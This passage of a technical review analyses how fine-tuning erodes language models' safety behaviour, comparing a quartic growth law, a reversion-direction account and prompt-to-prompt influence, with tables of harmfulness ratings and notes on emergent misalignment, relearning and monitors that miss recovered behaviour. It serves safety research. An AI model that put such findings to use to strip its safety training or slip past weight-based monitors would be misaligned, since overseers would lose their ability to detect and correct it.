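Although the growth is smooth, a researcher who tested this run every 10 steps would find nothing at step 10 and a large effect by step 40. A test 16 times as sensitive would detect the damage only 10 steps earlier, at step 10 instead of step 20. Stopping the run after 90% of its steps would prevent about a third of the damage, and stopping halfway would prevent 94%.

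### Where the quartic law applies

The law gives a lower bound for early training, but the proof does not establish how many steps count as early. The law also assumes that the gradient starts at a right angle to the sensitive directions. If the gradient points partly into them at the start, the straight part of the path also does damage, and the loss grows as $t^2$. A slight initial overlap $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon t$ to the movement along those directions, which is more than the bend adds until $t = 2\varepsilon/\gamma$.

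The proof also has a gap, because it leaves an error term of order $t^3$. This is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the bound doesn't strictly follow. The $t^3$ term disappears if the initial direction has no first-order effect at all on the model's aligned answers. A quartic law then holds, but the curvature of the model's outputs also contributes to it, and could increase the damage or partly cancel it.

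Because the proof assumes that the starting model is optimal, every change counts as damage, even a harmless rewording of a refusal. Real models are not optimal, and fine-tuning could improve some of their answers. An appendix relaxes this assumption, but only by assuming the quadratic lower bound directly.

Developers also rarely use plain gradient descent. Adam optimisers rescale each weight's gradient separately, so an update can move the weights along a direction that is perpendicular to the gradient. For example, in a model with two weights, a gradient of (3, 1) is perpendicular to a sensitive direction of (1, −3). Adam's first step changes both weights by about the same amount, along (1, 1), which has an absolute cosine of about 0.45 with the sensitive direction. Yongzhong Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, found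 a related effect over longer runs with AdamW, a common version of Adam. One slowly turning direction accounted for 60% to 80% of the weights' long-run displacement, though the gradients of individual batches hardly pointed along it.

Safety also may not be cleanly separable from a model's other behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, found that in five open models the directions that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. The quartic law doesn't require directions that affect safety alone. But if ordinary learning uses the directions that affect safety, a fine-tuning gradient is unlikely to start at right angles to them, which makes quadratic growth more plausible.

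The law's main limitation is that it describes how harmless data erodes good behaviour, not how bad data causes emergent misalignment. Training on bad medical advice probably pushes the model towards harmful answers from the first step, so the right angle the law depends on would be missing. The initial effect of training on insecure code is less clear.

Extending the law to a whole run also gives implausible results. Under the law, training at 3% of the default learning rate would leave less than a millionth of the damage. In Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment, about a quarter of the misalignment remained at that rate. The default run had presumably gone far beyond the early phase.

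#### Experiments on overlap

The experiments published with the law tested the quadratic formula for damage but did not test how damage grows over time. The experimenters fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the average ratings for six of the datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
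|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| General instructions, chosen to erode safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

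They estimated $F$ from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated it, as the theory requires. They then computed $\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$ for each finished model. When they trained all the weights, this overlap score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. The exception was the set of general instructions chosen to erode safety, which raised harmfulness a great deal without a clearly higher overlap. With LoRA, overlap and harmfulness had no clear relationship. They suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes the original $F$ a less reliable guide.

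Testing the fourth-power law would require measuring the loss at several points in one run. Six of the seven datasets had only 100 examples each, which at the stated batch settings comes to 25 steps when training all the weights and 75 with LoRA. Measuring the loss every few steps would have covered the period the law describes. Because the data include only final results, they fit quadratic growth just as well as fourth-power growth.

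The theory also implies that a defence which steers the first updates away from the sensitive directions will fail later unless it keeps adjusting to the curvature. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach et al., 2026) describes a method that uses second-order information to repair a model after fine-tuning. It raises the model's loss on harmful inputs while preserving its performance on the task. The method reduced harmful answers across several model families, which is encouraging for curvature-based repair but isn't evidence about how fast the damage grew.

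### A pull towards earlier behaviour

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, attribute the same erosion to the order of a model's training. They argue that the long early phases establish a dominant pattern of behaviour, and that later safety training moves the model only a short way from it. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, then tends to move the model back. They represent this tendency as a reversion direction in the model's activations, which points from the safety-trained state towards a reference point from the earlier phase.

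In their main experiments, the activations moved partly along the reversion direction from the start. The cosine between the movement and this direction was 0.429 after the first update and 0.647 by step 20. The share of the squared movement along this direction, which is the square of the cosine, therefore rose from 18% to 42%. The cosine was 0.648 at step 100, so nearly all of the turn towards the earlier state took place in the first 20 steps.

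The movement doesn't appear to start at right angles to the reversion direction. If the total movement grew in proportion to the number of steps, movement along that direction would have grown about 30-fold between steps 1 and 20, compared with 400-fold if it had grown with the square of time. However, the reversion direction is defined in terms of activations, while the quartic law concerns weights, so the two may not describe the same change.

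All 24 cosines that Poppi and Lukas checked were above the 99th percentile for random directions. This is weak evidence, because Nghiem and colleagues found in two models that benign and dangerous training can move activations in almost the same direction. Blocking movement along the reversion direction gives stronger evidence. It cut harmfulness at step 100 from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. It also changed the cosine to −0.211, so the blocked model moved away from its earlier state, which may explain some of the benefit. Poppi and Lukas do not claim to have found the only direction that matters for safety, or to have observed the dominant pattern directly.

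A return to earlier behaviour need not mean that the weights retrace their path. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines models whose weights had been edited to change a behaviour, for example to stop them refusing requests. If $E$ is the change made by the edit and $U$ the change made by later fine-tuning, the share of the edit that fine-tuning cancelled is

$$-\frac{\langle U, E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2}.$$

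Across 20 runs, the cancellation averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%, even where much of the old behaviour came back. The run with the largest cancellation also had the greatest recovery, but a change of less than 1% can hardly explain it. Fine-tuning evidently restored the behaviour in another way, so a monitor that checked for a reversal of the weights would have missed the recovery.

### Influence between prompts

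The remaining approach starts from a single training example and asks how learning it changes the model's answers to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this effect into three factors. For one token position, an update at learning rate $\eta$ on prompt $x$ with answer $y$ changes the log-probabilities for another prompt $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\; A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y).$$

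$G$ is the difference between the probabilities the model gave for $x$ and the answer it should have given. $K$, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a weight change that alters the model's raw scores for $x$ also alters its raw scores for $x'$. $A$ converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability. Real answers contain many tokens, so researchers often simplify further. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, applies the formula only to the first token.

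A case with two possible answers, one good and one bad, shows what this implies for spread. Scale the kernel so that a training prompt has an influence of 1 on itself and $k$ on the other prompt. If the model gives the bad answer with probability $q$ on the training prompt, each step raises the log-odds of the bad answer there by $2\eta(1-q)$, and on the other prompt by $k$ times as much. Writing $\ell$ for the log-odds and $\ell_0$ for their starting values, a constant $k$ gives

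$$\ell(x') = \ell_0(x') + k\,\bigl[\ell(x) - \ell_0(x)\bigr].$$

The next table assumes that the bad answer starts at 0.1% on every prompt.

| Bad answers on training prompts | On a distant prompt ($k=0.3$) | On a similar prompt ($k=0.7$) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 11% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 99% | 3.1% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 5.9% | 94% |

The two-number model of leakage from triggers is the same calculation with $k$ at one half. The formula also reproduces Mukherjee and colleagues' straight line between trained and untrained subjects almost directly, because log-odds and the bell-curve scale they used have nearly the same shape over most of their range. It reproduces Zhang and colleagues' logarithmic loss curves approximately, because near saturation the log-odds of the trained answer roughly equal minus the logarithm of the loss. On this account, medical advice spreads to general questions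 sooner than insecure code does because the model represents it as more similar to those questions.

Training past saturation should have a small but lasting effect. As $q$ approaches 1, each step moves the model less, and with plain gradient descent the log-odds grow only logarithmically with training time. Training ten times as long then multiplies the odds of a bad answer on the other prompt by $10^k$, about 2 for the distant prompt and 5 for the similar one. Adam's rescaling would speed up this slow phase.

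The calculation assumes that $k$ stays roughly constant. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that this is close to true for very wide networks with small learning rates, and that Ren and Sutherland found a weaker version in language models, where the relative influence of one prompt on others stays fairly stable. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) adds that fine-tuning behaves like learning with a fixed kernel if a penalty keeps the weights close to their starting values. The assumption is less safe for long runs or high learning rates. Training may also gradually lower $k$ if it teaches the model to separate two kinds of prompt, as contrasting examples do for triggers.

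Drift can start late even with a fixed kernel if two influences cancel at first. Suppose some training examples push the model's responses to an unrelated prompt towards bad answers, and others push them equally hard towards good ones. If the model learns the second group faster, that group's influence fades first and the responses begin to drift towards bad answers. The initial change is proportional to the square of time, as in the quartic law.

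Ren and Sutherland used the framework mainly to explain other side effects. A fine-tuned model may answer one question with phrases or facts from the training answer to another, and in their experiments these mismatched answers kept becoming more likely during supervised training. They also explain why direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, can go wrong if it runs for too long. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer that is already very unlikely shifts probability to the model's current most likely output, and eventually even the preferred answer loses probability. Ren's later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the approach to reinforcement learning, with a score that identifies the most harmful tokens before the update.

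#### Rebound and relearning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, apply the same kernel to the overall probability $S$ that a model gives an aligned answer. In the simplest case, with one token position and no token shared between aligned and misaligned answers, the change in $S$ is proportional to

$$S(1-S)\Bigl[\underbrace{\textstyle\sum_i (a_i - m_i)\,p_i}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\;S\textstyle\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_i m_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Bigr],$$

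where $a_i$ and $m_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ among the model's aligned and misaligned answers, and $p_i$ is its share of the training data. The driving force favours whichever kind of answer the data resembles. The rebound force pushes down whatever the model does most, especially if it always does it in the same way. If all the aligned answers start with one token, $\sum a_i^2$ is 1, but if they are spread evenly over ten tokens, it is only 0.1.

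This rebound depends on the model's current outputs and, despite its name, is not a memory of earlier training. If the training data had exactly the same distribution as those outputs, the two forces would cancel and $S$ would not change.

To test the theory, Huang, Chen and Dong varied the length of a first stage of fine-tuning and tracked the effects of a second, opposing stage step by step. The backdoor removal experiments had not done this. They used base models of 2 billion to 8 billion parameters after brief instruction training. In one set of runs, they trained the models on misaligned data and then on benign data. The misalignment rate returned to its starting level within a few steps of the second stage, however long the first had lasted.

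The researchers then trained on the misaligned data again, starting from second-stage checkpoints whose misalignment matched the original rate as closely as possible. Although these models looked alike, those with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster. The same pattern appeared with safety training and with a harmless behaviour, writing positive or negative film reviews. Longer narrow training therefore seems to leave a trace that behavioural tests can't detect, even though it doesn't delay the recovery.

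Models trained on less varied safety data also lost their safety faster, as the rebound term implies, even when the second stage used ordinary instructions. All these results concern the direction of the effects and can't confirm the sizes the formula gives for the two forces, which are too complex to measure in a language model.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

| Account | Onset | After the task is learned | Early stopping |
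|---|---|---|---|
| Quartic law | Very little change at first, then rapid acceleration | No prediction | Removes most of the damage if it comes early enough |
| Reversion direction | From the first step | Depends on how far the model still is from its earlier state | Limits the distance moved, but blocking the direction costs less learning |
| Influence between prompts | From the first step, faster on similar prompts | Slow further spread | Reduces spread and learning together |

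The two accounts should differ most clearly in the log-odds of bad answers under ordinary prompts, which researchers can estimate from prepared answers. If the influence between prompts is constant, the log-odds rise linearly until the model has nearly learned the task. Under the quartic law, they start flat and change with the square of time. Suppose that the rate of bad answers starts at 0.01% and reaches 1% at step 40. A linear rise in the log-odds would give a rate of 0.1% at step 20 and 9% at step 60. A quadratic rise would give 0.03% and 76%, if it continued that far. A few hundred answers sampled at step 20 would be too few to distinguish these curves.

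*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a shift at the first step of fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence that drift begins immediately, because fine-tuning on ordinary chat had a similar effect.

Comparing runs at different learning rates would further test the influence account. If the account is right, all the runs should fall on one line with slope $k$ when the log-odds on ordinary prompts are plotted against the log-odds on training prompts. A line that bends upwards after saturation would mean that the influence between prompts had grown during training, which would be the best evidence for a distinct late phase of spread.

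To isolate reversion to earlier behaviour, researchers could take two models that behave alike but have different training histories, and fine-tune both on the same unrelated data. If one had originally answered formally and the other casually, before both learned the same neutral style, a reversion direction should make the first more formal and the second more casual. Testing a harmless trait like style would also show whether reversion is a general effect of training history or specific to safety training.
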